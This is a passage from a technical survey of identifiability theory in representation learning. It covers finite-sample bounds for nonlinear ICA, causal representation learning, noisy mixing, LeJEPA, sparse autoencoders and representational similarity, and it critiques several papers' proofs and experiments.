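Each term on the left depends on a single $y_i$, so differentiating with respect to two different coordinates $y_j$ and $y_k$ makes the left side vanish. The last term on the right does not depend on $u$, and subtracting the equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes it. This leaves

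$$\sum_i \Bigl[\Delta q_i''\; \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + \Delta q_i'\; \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}\Bigr] = 0,$$

where $\Delta q_i'$ and $\Delta q_i''$ are the changes in the first and second derivatives of $q_i$ between $u_0$ and $u$.

For each pair $(j, k)$, this is a linear equation in $2d$ unknowns: $d$ products of first derivatives and $d$ mixed second derivatives. Each additional value of $u$ gives another equation in the same unknowns. If $2d$ of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns are zero. Because the products of first derivatives are then zero, no source can depend on two of the estimated coordinates. The method therefore identifies the sources up to order and elementwise transformation.

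The independence condition, known as variability, requires at least $2d + 1$ values of $u$, which means five for two sources and 21 for ten. Even with enough values, the condition fails if the sources are zero-mean Gaussians and only their variances change. In that case $q_i'$ is always $s_i$ times $q_i''$, so the equations are not independent and this proof fails.

### The first finite-sample bound

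With $n$ samples, the learned $r$ is only close to $r^*$, and its derivatives can still be far off if it has tiny, rapid ripples. Lyu and Fu get round this in three steps:

1. *From the sample to the population.* They bound the classifier's excess loss, meaning how much worse it does on new data than the ideal classifier. One part of the bound is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$, which measures how well the available functions can fit random labels on $n$ points. For networks with bounded weights it is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Another part, $\nu$, is the excess loss of the best function in the class, and more data cannot reduce it.
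2. *From the loss to the function.* If $|r| \le \alpha$, the logistic loss, as a function of $r$, has a second derivative of at least $e^\alpha/(1+e^\alpha)^2$. This property is called restricted strong convexity, and it means that a small excess loss implies a small mean squared difference between the learned $\hat r$ and $r^*$.
3. *From the function to its derivatives.* They replace the mixed derivative by a finite difference, computed from the values at four nearby points. A small step between the points magnifies the error in $\hat r$, while a large step approximates the derivative badly. They choose the step that balances the two, assuming that the fourth derivatives of $\hat r - r^*$ are bounded.

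Their error measure is the vector of mixed second derivatives,

$$\gamma_{jk} = \left(\frac{\partial^2 v_1}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 v_d}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}\right),$$

which would be zero for every pair with unlimited data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, their appendix gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\gamma_{jk}\rVert \le C\left(\mathfrak{R}_n + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/4},$$

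up to constant factors inside the bracket. The constant $C$ grows with the number of sources and with $\alpha$, and it shrinks when the equations for different values of $u$ are further from being linearly dependent.

If $\nu = 0$, the excess loss is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the typical error in $\hat r$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$. Numerical differentiation halves the exponent again, so the bound on the error falls like $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times as many samples. If $\nu$ is positive, the bound never falls below a constant times $\nu^{1/4}$, so even an excess loss of $\nu = 0.0001$ keeps it at or above 0.1 times that constant.

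In this bound, a larger network makes $\nu$ smaller, because it can come closer to the ideal function, but it makes $\mathfrak{R}_n$ larger. The best network size should therefore grow with the number of samples.

The main theorem states the bound for the mean of $\lVert\gamma_{jk}\rVert^2$, with the exponent $1/2$. This does not follow from the appendix, because a bound on the mean of a quantity does not bound the mean of its square. A more basic flaw in the error measure is that $\gamma_{jk}$ can be zero for all pairs when the estimates still mix the sources, which Lyu and Fu wrongly claim is impossible. If the true sources were $s_1 = y_1 + y_2$ and $s_2 = y_1 - y_2$, for example, all mixed second derivatives would vanish, although each estimate mixes both sources. The mistake does not invalidate their proof, because it bounds a longer vector that also contains the products $\frac{\partial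 v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k}$, which are 1 and $-1$ in the example.

Even so, the theorem is of little use for planning an experiment, because it does not convert the derivatives into an MCC and its constant $C$ is huge. For two sources, data of length at most 1, and three-layer networks whose weight matrices each have a Frobenius norm of 2 (the norm of a $4 \times 4$ identity matrix), Lyu and Fu's formula gives $\alpha \approx 107$. Since $C$ grows like $e^{\alpha/4}$, this contributes a factor of more than $10^{11}$.

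### What their experiments support

Lyu and Fu tested the trade-off on artificial data with two sources and five time segments, the fewest that satisfy the variability condition. A small random network mixed the sources, and the learner used networks with three hidden layers of equal width, from 4 to 512 units. They scored recovery by the mutual information between each source and its estimate, averaged over five runs. With both 5,000 and 10,000 samples, the score rose up to a width of 64 and then declined.

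In a second experiment, $u$ was another nonlinear mixture of the same sources with added noise. Performance started to decline at a width of 128 with 5,000 samples, but only at 256 with 10,000. The theory predicts this shift. Another experiment extracted five latents from 14-channel recordings of brain activity and used them to predict whether the person's eyes were open. Test error was higher for widths above 128. The true sources are unknown here, so this result concerns how useful the latents are, not how well they were recovered.

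The experiments support the trade-off but do not test the rate, which would require many more sample sizes than the two used. They also use ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump, whereas the theorem requires four derivatives. An overly wide network might do worse for reasons unrelated to $\mathfrak{R}_n$, such as harder optimisation.

### A faster rate that remains unproved

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a complete answer for the contrastive method. To reach an MCC of $1 - \varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, the necessary and sufficient sample size is supposedly of order

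$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions for two different values of $u$. The paper also advertises a convergence rate of $1/n$, which seems to conflict with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The two refer to different errors. The rate of $1/n$ is for the excess loss $E(\hat g)$, meaning how much worse the trained encoder $\hat g$ does than the best encoder $g^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in MCC. A square root connects them:

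$$E(\hat g) \le C_1\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad 1 - \mathrm{MCC} \le C_2\sqrt{\frac{E(\hat g)}{\Delta}}.$$

Jiang assumes smooth mixing with a smooth inverse, a smooth loss, encoders with a Rademacher complexity of at most order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and a positive $\Delta$. Jiang also assumes that the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean. Sampling noise then fades as the encoder approaches the optimum, which is a standard route to a rate of $1/n$. However, the proof starts from an inequality with a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and mistakenly drops this term in the last line. If the term is kept, the proof only gives an excess loss of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

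The second inequality depends on local strong convexity, in the form

$$E(g) \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\lVert g - g^*\rVert^2$$

for encoders near $g^*$. This is much stronger than the convexity that Lyu and Fu use. Theirs concerns the logistic loss as a function of the single number $r$, and they prove it by taking two derivatives. The condition here is that every small change to the encoder produces a noticeable loss, so a nearly optimal loss guarantees nearly correct sources. That is the stability an approximate identifiability theorem is supposed to establish. Jiang derives it from $\Delta > 0$ in two sentences about Fisher information.

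A positive $\Delta$ can't be enough. Suppose there are three independent Gaussian sources and $u$ shifts only the mean of the first. Then $\Delta$ can be as large as we like, but swirling the other two sources changes neither the distribution of the data nor the loss. Even when all sources respond to $u$, the loss in this paper depends on $g(x)$ only through the probabilities it implies for the values of $u$. With five values of $u$ and ten sources, as in the paper's main simulations, only four of these probabilities are free, so the encoder's output can usually move in six directions at each $x$ without affecting the loss.

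Part of the claim still holds if we assume strong convexity. Near the optimum, $1 - \mathrm{MCC}$ is at most proportional to the square of the encoder's error, whereas the paper uses a weaker, linear bound. Combining this quadratic bound with the excess loss of $\sqrt{d/n}$ that the proof supports gives a sufficient sample size of order $d/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$. If the excess loss fell like $1/n$, order $1/\varepsilon$ samples would suffice by the same argument, which contradicts the paper's lower bound.

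The proof of the lower bound is invalid. It uses $2^d$ problems that differ in the signs of the sources' mean shifts but share one mixing function, so an estimator that always outputs the inverse of that function scores an MCC of 1 on all of them without using any data. The proof also takes the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ from standard results rather than deriving it from the construction.

Jiang's simulations don't fill the gap. With ten sources and $\Delta = 1$, the error should fall by a factor of 4.5 as $n$ rises from 500 to 10,000. In the best training configuration it fell by about 0.4 per cent, and in many others it rose. The paper attributes this to imperfect optimisation, noting that the error did fall when training started near the true solution. But it fell by only 11 per cent, from 0.576 to 0.513.

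Two other experiments fit the predicted dependence on $d$ and $\Delta$ almost perfectly, but these fits are not credible evidence for the scaling laws. The sample size needed for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was exactly $500d$ at four values of $d$, which gives 5,000 samples for ten sources. Yet when another experiment in the same paper trained encoders with ten sources, 5,000 samples and the same $\Delta$, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65. These encoders had an MCC of at most 0.47, whereas a random rotation of ten independent sources would score about 0.61 on the paper's version of the measure.

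### Causal variables and interventions

Interventions can provide the extra information instead of an auxiliary variable, and the latents may then depend on each other. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover such latents and the graph of how they influence each other. The finite-sample results so far cover only linear mixing.

*Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) studies data from one environment without interventions and $d$ environments with one intervention each. Each intervention changes how one latent, the target, responds to its direct causes, or parents, in the graph. The learner must estimate the score, the gradient of the log-density, in every environment. The latents' joint density is a product with one factor per latent, and an intervention changes only the target's factor. The difference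 between the scores with and without the intervention is therefore nonzero only in the coordinates of the target and its parents. Linear mixing maps these differences into a low-dimensional subspace of the observed space. Any direction in this subspace extracts the target, up to mixing with its parents.

To find these subspaces, the algorithm averages the outer products of the estimated score differences and decides which eigenvalues of the resulting matrices count as zero. The sample size depends on several quantities:

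- the accuracy of the score estimator;
- how much the interventions change the scores;
- the size of the mixing matrix;
- the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, $\eta^*$, over all sums of these matrices for different subsets of environments.

With a kernel-based score estimator, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples, times logarithmic factors, if the other quantities stay fixed, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

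In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 latents, however, Acartürk and colleagues found that $\eta^*$ decays exponentially with the number of latents, since it is a minimum over exponentially many subsets. When $\eta^*$ is small, the permitted error in the scores is proportional to it, and the bound on the sample size grows with the inverse fourth power of that error. A tenfold drop in $\eta^*$ therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000, so the guarantee deteriorates with dimension much faster than the factor $d^2$ suggests. In the simulations, recovery of the graph was also very sensitive to errors in the scores, because a single misjudged eigenvalue changes the estimated rank of a matrix.

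Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, avoid score estimation by using interventions that each hit several unknown latents and remove all variation in them. The data in each environment then lie in the subspace spanned by the mixing-matrix columns of the remaining latents. Suppose latents 1 and 2 still vary in one environment and latents 1 and 3 in another. The data fill two planes, which meet in a line that gives the column for latent 1. Recovering every column this way requires, for each pair of latents, one environment that targets the first but not the second and another that targets the second but not the first. Six well-chosen environments are enough for 20 latents, and the number needed for $d$ latents grows only like $\log d$.

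The method needs only covariance matrices, which converge faster than scores. If $B$ is the mixing matrix, with $p$ rows, the estimation error per column is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^*}\cdot\frac{\lambda^+}{\lambda^-}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}.$$

Here $r$ is the largest number of latents that still vary in any environment, $\lambda^+$ and $\lambda^-$ are the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrices, and $1 - \rho^*$ is the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of $B^\top B$. If two columns of $B$ are nearly parallel, this ratio is close to zero, and the subspaces meet at such small angles that their intersection is hard to locate.

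Recovering the graph takes more data. It uses two undisturbed data sets with different noise levels in the latents. The weakest causal effect must exceed a threshold of order $\sqrt{d^2\log(pn)/n}$, multiplied by the cube of the ratio $\lambda^+/\lambda^-$. Compared with a ratio of 1, a ratio of 3 therefore raises the threshold 27-fold and the required sample size more than 700-fold.

The assumption of noiseless mixing makes the bound for $B$ oddly weak. Without noise, every observation lies exactly in its environment's subspace, so any $r$ linearly independent observations span it. In the model as stated, a few samples per environment would therefore determine $B$ exactly, up to order and scale, and sampling error would matter only for the graph. Measurement noise moves the observations out of the subspace, so neither this argument nor the theorem applies.

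## Noise, dependent sources and other wrong assumptions

Most identifiability theorems recover the latents by inverting the mixing function, but noise makes exact inversion impossible. If the observations are $X = f(S) + \varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of $S$, they generally lie outside the range of $f$. The usual remedy is to recover the distribution of the noise-free data $f(S)$ and then apply a noiseless theorem to it.

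### Known noise

Khemakhem and colleagues took this route in 2020 for nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, point out that this theorem requires exact knowledge of the noise distribution. The first step uses the characteristic function $\varphi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{it\cdot X}]$, which determines a distribution completely. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs, so

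$$\varphi_{f(S)}(t) = \frac{\varphi_X(t)}{\varphi_\varepsilon(t)}.$$

This division is called deconvolution. The characteristic function of Gaussian noise is never zero, so unlimited data would determine the distribution of $f(S)$ exactly, even if the noise were very strong.

With limited data, the division amplifies sampling error. In one dimension, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has $\varphi_\varepsilon(t) = e^{-\sigma^2t^2/2}$. An estimate of $\varphi_X(t)$ from $n$ samples has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the division multiplies this error by $e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$. Beyond $t \approx \sqrt{\ln n}/\sigma$ the error exceeds 1, the largest absolute value a characteristic function can have. With a million samples, we can therefore detect ripples in the density of $f(S)$ only if their wavelength is at least about $1.7\sigma$. Detecting ripples of half that wavelength would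 take about $10^{24}$ samples. Laplace noise amplifies errors less, because its characteristic function falls only like $1/t^2$.

If the noise is assumed to have standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ when the true value is $\sigma$, the quotient is off by a factor of $e^{(\hat\sigma^2 - \sigma^2)t^2/2}$. Some noise remains in the data if $\hat\sigma$ is too low. If it is too high, the factor grows without limit as $|t|$ increases, and the quotient may not be the characteristic function of any distribution, in which case the noiseless theorem cannot be applied.

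### Unknown noise

Hälvä and colleagues prove that one needs no knowledge of the noise distribution if the data form a time series or have a similar structure, such as positions on a grid. They assume that the noise at one time is independent of the noise at every other time. Any dependence between two observations must then come from the signal. For example, the covariance between $X_1$ and $X_2$ equals the covariance between $f(S_1)$ and $f(S_2)$, because the noise terms contribute nothing to it.

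Their first theorem extends this reasoning from covariances to whole distributions. The noisy data determine both the distribution of the noise-free series and that of the noise, up to a constant that one can move from one to the other. The noise need not even have a finite variance. The noise-free data, however, must meet three conditions:

- Their tails must fall faster than $e^{-c|x|^{3/2}}$, up to constants. This allows tails somewhat heavier than a Gaussian's, but excludes Laplace tails.
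- The values at two different times must depend on each other in a non-degenerate way.
- No projection of the data may contain an independent Gaussian part, since that part might equally well belong to the noise.

The proof builds on *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020), which covered noisy linear ICA but required lighter tails. A second theorem concerns unmixing the resulting noise-free series. It shows that the mixing function is identifiable up to order and elementwise transformation if each source depends on its own past and this dependence is nearly Gaussian for at most one source.

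Both theorems are exact and give no rate. They also assume that the noise is independent from one observation to the next. If a sensor drifts slowly, neighbouring observations share part of its error, and the method will treat that part as signal.

### Recovering a distribution is not recovering a latent

Even if we know $f$, the latent distribution and the noise distribution exactly, we can't recover the latent exactly from a single noisy observation. Suppose $S$ is a standard Gaussian and a sensor measures $X = S + \varepsilon$, where the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best estimate of $S$ is $X/1.25$, which has a correlation of 0.89 with $S$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.45. Observing other values of $S$ doesn't improve either figure, but adding sensors that observe the same value can. With 100 sensors whose noise is independent, the error falls to 0.05.

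For nonlinear mixing, the error also depends on how much $f$ stretches or shrinks each latent direction. If $f$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, noise of a given size causes roughly a hundred times as much error in that direction. An MCC well below 1 may therefore reflect noise in individual observations rather than a failure to learn the model.

### A theorem that needs Gaussian latents

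A guarantee can also fail because the latent variables do not have the distribution it assumes. Linear ICA, for example, fails if the sources are Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves a theorem about LeJEPA that holds only if the latent variables are Gaussian. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as neighbouring video frames. One term in its loss pulls the two representations together. Another pushes the distribution of all representations towards a standard Gaussian, which prevents the encoder from mapping everything to the same point.

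They model the latents as $n$ independent standard Gaussians, with the second member of each pair given by

$$S' = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $h$ be the map from true latents to representations. If $h(S)$ is exactly standard Gaussian, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(S') - h(S)\rVert^2 \ge 2(1-\rho)n,$$

with equality only if $h$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The mixing function can be highly nonlinear.

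The proof splits each output of $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution. A degree-$k$ Hermite polynomial has correlation $\rho^k$ between the two views. If a fraction $w_k$ of an output's variance has degree $k$, the output's correlation is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho,$$

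so any nonlinearity increases the loss. The swirl that defeats ordinary nonlinear ICA satisfies the Gaussian constraint perfectly, but its nonlinear terms lower the correlation between views.

The same calculation gives a bound for imperfect training. Each unit of nonlinear variance raises the loss by at least $2(\rho - \rho^2)$. If the loss is within $\delta$ of its minimum, the nonlinear variance is therefore at most $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. Klindt and colleagues also allow the covariance matrix of the representations to differ from the identity by $\epsilon$, measured by the square root of the sum of squared differences. (The minimum then scales with the total variance.) For some rotation $Q$,

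$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(S) - QS\rVert^2 \le D + (\epsilon + D)^2.$$

The root-mean-square error thus falls only as $\sqrt\delta$. With two latents and $\rho = 0.95$, the lowest possible loss is 0.2. A loss of 0.21 allows an error of 0.34, even with $\epsilon = 0$. For comparison, the latent vector has a root-mean-square length of 1.41.

This bound still assumes exactly Gaussian latents. A converse theorem shows that no other distribution will do, among independent latents that keep the same distribution over time and change by a deterministic step plus independent noise. The proof describes these changes by a diffusion of constant strength $K$. For a latent with density $p$, the functions $\phi$ that the loss favours satisfy

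$$K\bigl[\phi'' + (\log p)'\,\phi'\bigr] = -\lambda\phi.$$

If $\phi$ is linear, say $\phi(s) = as + b$, then $\phi'' = 0$ and $(\log p)'$ must be linear too, which makes $p$ Gaussian.

For other distributions, the favoured function is still monotonic, so it distorts the latent's scale without losing information. The distortion can be slight, as when a latent diffuses between $-1$ and 1 and reflects at the ends. Its distribution is then uniform, and the favoured function is $\sin(\pi s/2)$, which has a correlation of 0.993 with $s$. Klindt and colleagues suggest that latents with identical distributions and dynamics would be recovered as a rotation of such distorted variables, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work. In that case, linear ICA could usually undo the rotation.

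In two-dimensional simulations with latent distributions ranging from very heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, linear recovery was best when the latents were Gaussian. A related method that only whitens the representations did much worse with heavy tails, while LeJEPA, which uses a full Gaussian penalty, tolerated them better.

### Unequal speeds and the wrong number of latents

Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. With joint angles drawn from the Gaussian model and $\rho$ of 0.9 or more, a linear function of the true angles explained 95 per cent of the variance in the representation. With angles from the arm's actual movements, it never explained more than 50 per cent.

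The movements violated several assumptions at once, and unequal speeds may have mattered as much as the non-Gaussian distribution. The theorem assumes that all latents have the same correlation $\rho$ between views. Suppose a slow latent has a correlation of 0.99 and a fast one 0.97. The centred square of the slow latent has a correlation of about 0.98, so an encoder with two outputs does better by representing the slow latent and its square than by representing both latents. Klindt and colleagues confirmed this failure in experiments with Gaussian latents. Avoiding it requires the fastest latent's correlation to exceed the square of the slowest latent's correlation.

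The robot-arm results roughly follow this rule. For frames two steps apart, the joints had correlations of 0.999 and 0.996. The square of the first is 0.998, which is larger than the second, so the rule was not satisfied, and a linear readout of the second joint had an $R^2$ of only 0.01. For frames 16 steps apart, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.963, which just satisfy the rule, and the $R^2$ was 0.87.

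The theorem also requires as many outputs as latents, and Klindt and colleagues leave other cases open. For latents with equal speeds, the Hermite calculation suggests that with too few outputs, every set of perpendicular directions in latent space achieves the same loss, so training doesn't determine which latents the outputs represent. It also suggests that if there are too many outputs and the loss only whitens them, the extra outputs encode quadratic functions of the latents. Rotating all the outputs together leaves the loss unchanged, so the quadratic terms can spread into every output. A linear regression on all the outputs would still recover the latents, but every individual output may be a nonlinear function of them.

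### Dependent sources

Linear ICA makes its estimates uncorrelated, so it can't fully recover sources that are correlated. If two sources have correlation $r$, the highest MCC that any pair of uncorrelated estimates can reach is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+r} + \sqrt{1-r}}{2} \approx 1 - \frac{r^2}{8}.$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is 0.966, which corresponds to an error of 26 per cent of each source's standard deviation. For small $r$ the unavoidable error is about $r/2$. An actual algorithm can do worse because it also has to find the right rotation.

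If the mixing is nonlinear and the sources are dependent, one can use a theorem that doesn't assume independence, such as the one for nearly isometric mixing, or extra data from interventions.

### Sparse autoencoders and the limits of reconstruction

Researchers who try to interpret neural networks have to recover more latents than there are observed dimensions. They often use sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector $x$ of a network's internal activations by $Dz$ plus a constant. The columns of the dictionary $D$ are directions meant to represent concepts, and the code $z$ gives the strength of each concept. A typical dictionary has 4,096 columns for 768-dimensional activations, and each code has at most 40 nonzero entries. Training minimises the reconstruction error, and users often take a low error as a sign that they have found the network's real concepts.

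Even with the correct dictionary, a code that reconstructs an activation perfectly can be wrong. Suppose the concepts in a plane have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The activation $(1, 1)$ could come from the first two concepts with strength 1 each, or from the third alone with strength $\sqrt2$. Choosing the sparsest code selects the third concept, even when the activation came from the first two.

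*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, analyses this case in general. It gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the latents that hold even when the reconstruction is exact and the dictionary is correct. The upper bound depends on how sparse the codes are and on the dictionary's coherence (how nearly parallel its directions are). The lower bound comes from unstable dynamics between the encoder and the decoder. A penalty that makes the latents more self-consistent improved recovery on synthetic and real data.

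Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove both a negative and a positive result. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different concepts on some inputs. Their positive result requires that combinations of concepts be nearly perpendicular, in the sense that

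$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ that uses only the concepts active in some pair of inputs. The codes must also be varied enough. In particular, no two concepts may always occur together, which limits how dependent the latents can be. Two autoencoders that reconstruct every input with squared error at most $\epsilon$ then have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and the difference vanishes as $\epsilon \to 0$.

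The code part of the argument is short if the dictionaries are already equal. Both $Dz$ and $Dz'$ lie within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the same input, so they are at most $2\sqrt\epsilon$ apart. If the condition above covers $z - z'$, it follows that

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2\sqrt\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

Their autoencoders had average squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18 on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1. Even with $\delta = 0$ and the same error on every input, the bound would be about 0.8, nearly the length of the codes. The theorem therefore guarantees little for autoencoders of this quality.

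The encoder is another source of error. Sparse autoencoders usually compute the code by applying a single linear map and keeping only the largest entries. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on synthetic data from a random dictionary. In one version, the two runs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but their sets of active concepts overlapped by only 49 per cent (intersection divided by union). When a slower algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 91 per cent. A five-step encoder raised it to almost 100 per cent and nearly eliminated the reconstruction error. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) likewise replaced the linear encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and recovered dictionaries and codes almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings.

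On Pythia, however, the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, while the overlap between the concepts learned in different runs fell from 53 to 38 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can reconstruct synthetic data well without recovering the underlying features, and that simple random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on real activations.

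More data would not fix all of these failures. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that even with unlimited data, the reconstruction objective can favour merging several concepts into one or splitting one into several. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that assuming the wrong number of active concepts produces wrong concepts, and that most commonly used autoencoders set this number too low. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that standard sparse autoencoders generally shrink some true concepts and lose others. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, in *Projecting Assumptions*, used synthetic concepts that violated each design's assumptions to show that different designs miss different kinds of concepts. Chen et al. (2026), however, give a training algorithm with a recovery guarantee in *Taming Polysemanticity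 in LLMs*, and have applied a practical variant to language models with up to two billion parameters.

### A test on an optical bench

Researchers mostly test methods for causal representation learning on simulated data. Even elaborate simulations, such as the benchmark *CausalVerse* (2025), leave out the imperfections of real instruments. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge therefore tested three methods on a physical device whose true latents they controlled.

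The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two motorised rotating polarising filters between them. The five latents are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. The data include camera images, light-sensor readings, the current drawn by the light source, and measurements of the two angles. Pixel values are roughly linear in the brightness settings except in overexposed areas, and the filters multiply the light's intensity by $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$.

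Gamella and colleagues set the latents' values themselves, following each method's assumptions about their distribution, so only the step from latents to data could violate the theory's assumptions. To isolate the effect of this step, they repeated each test with a noiseless simulator. The simulator generated sensor readings from a physical model and images from a small neural network trained on real ones.

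| Method | Extra information | Real data | Simulated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | One intervention on each latent | MCC 0.29 | MCC 0.89 |
| Multiview | Groups of measurements that share latents | Colours recovered, angles not | About the same |
| CITRIS | Time order and the target of each intervention | Average $R^2$ 0.09 | Average $R^2$ 0.12 |

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues developed the contrastive method, mostly assuming noiseless mixing. Gamella and colleagues ran it on 60,000 images. On the simulated ones, it recovered the latents fairly well, and its causal graph had two errors. On the real ones, the graph had 7.6 errors on average and changed drastically between training runs. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, because noise was the main difference between the two data sets. The simulator may also have left out other small effects,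 such as reflections from the filter frames, so adding noise to the simulated images would be a more direct test. The filter positions change the relative strength of the real noise, so it is not simply additive, and a deconvolution theorem for additive noise would not cover it.

The other methods that failed did about as badly on clean data, so noise doesn't explain their failures. The multiview method, by Yao and colleagues, looks for latents that two groups of measurements share. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates an assumption of its theory. But it failed to recover either filter angle from the images and a nearly perfect measurement of that angle. The part of the network that processed the angle measurements worked, but the part that processed images didn't extract the angles.

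The images contained the information, since a network of the same design could recover it when trained on the correct answers. But it was probably faint, because the dimming depends only on the difference between the filters' angles. Turning both filters by the same angle leaves the dimming unchanged and affects the images only in subtler ways. In the terms used for nearly isometric mixing, $f$ severely shrinks one direction of latent space. An exact theorem requires only that different latents give different images, however small the difference.

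CITRIS failed to separate the latents even with a sequence of 100,000 observations, most of them used for training. Training for twice as long did not help. Neither did reducing the number of latent dimensions from the default 16 to the correct five, so a wrong number of latents is unlikely to be the main cause. Despite a large search over training settings, Gamella and colleagues could not rule out poor optimisation, an unsuitable network or too little data for either CITRIS or the multiview method.

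Buchholz and Yao helped to run the code for their methods. Discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and colleagues led to an erratum, which clarifies that different settings of the device always produce different images and corrects a statement about the multiview method's $R^2$ score.

Yao and Locatello have since criticised the usual scores in work separate from the optical test. The $R^2$ score is hard to interpret when latents are dependent. If two latents have a correlation of 0.8, a perfect copy of the first also explains 64 per cent of the variance of the second. In *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead test whether each learned variable still depends on a given true latent once the other true latents are known, and count how often the answers differ from what the method's theorem implies. Such a score would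 distinguish mixing from correlation between the latents, but the angles that the image encoder failed to extract would still be missing.

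## When nearly equal predictions leave representations different

Two networks trained on the same task usually make similar but not identical predictions, because training stops short of the optimum. For a large class of classifiers and language models, a theorem guarantees that networks with identical predictions have the same internal representation up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee no longer holds when the predictions are only nearly identical in KL divergence. It still holds under a stricter measure of closeness that gives unlikely outcomes as much weight as likely ones.

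### The exact theorem

The models take an input $x$, such as an image or the beginning of a text, and give each label $y$ (a class, or a possible next token) the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

The embedding $f(x)$ is a vector of $M$ numbers that a neural network computes from the input $x$. The model also assigns each label $y$ a vector $g(y)$, called the unembedding, and the label's logit is the inner product of $f(x)$ and $g(y)$. In this section, $f$ is the learned representation, not a mixing function, and the theorems compare two trained models.

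Pick a reference label $y_0$. The denominator cancels from the log-ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x) = f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y) - g(y_0)\bigr).$$

Now take $M$ other labels and make the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$. If a second model $(f', g')$ makes the same predictions, its log-ratios are the same too, so $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input. When $L$ is invertible, it follows that

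$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top,$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every $x$. Roeder and colleagues proved this under what they call the diversity condition. It requires that some choice of labels make $L$ invertible and, to ensure that $A$ is invertible as well, that the differences between embeddings also span all $M$ dimensions.

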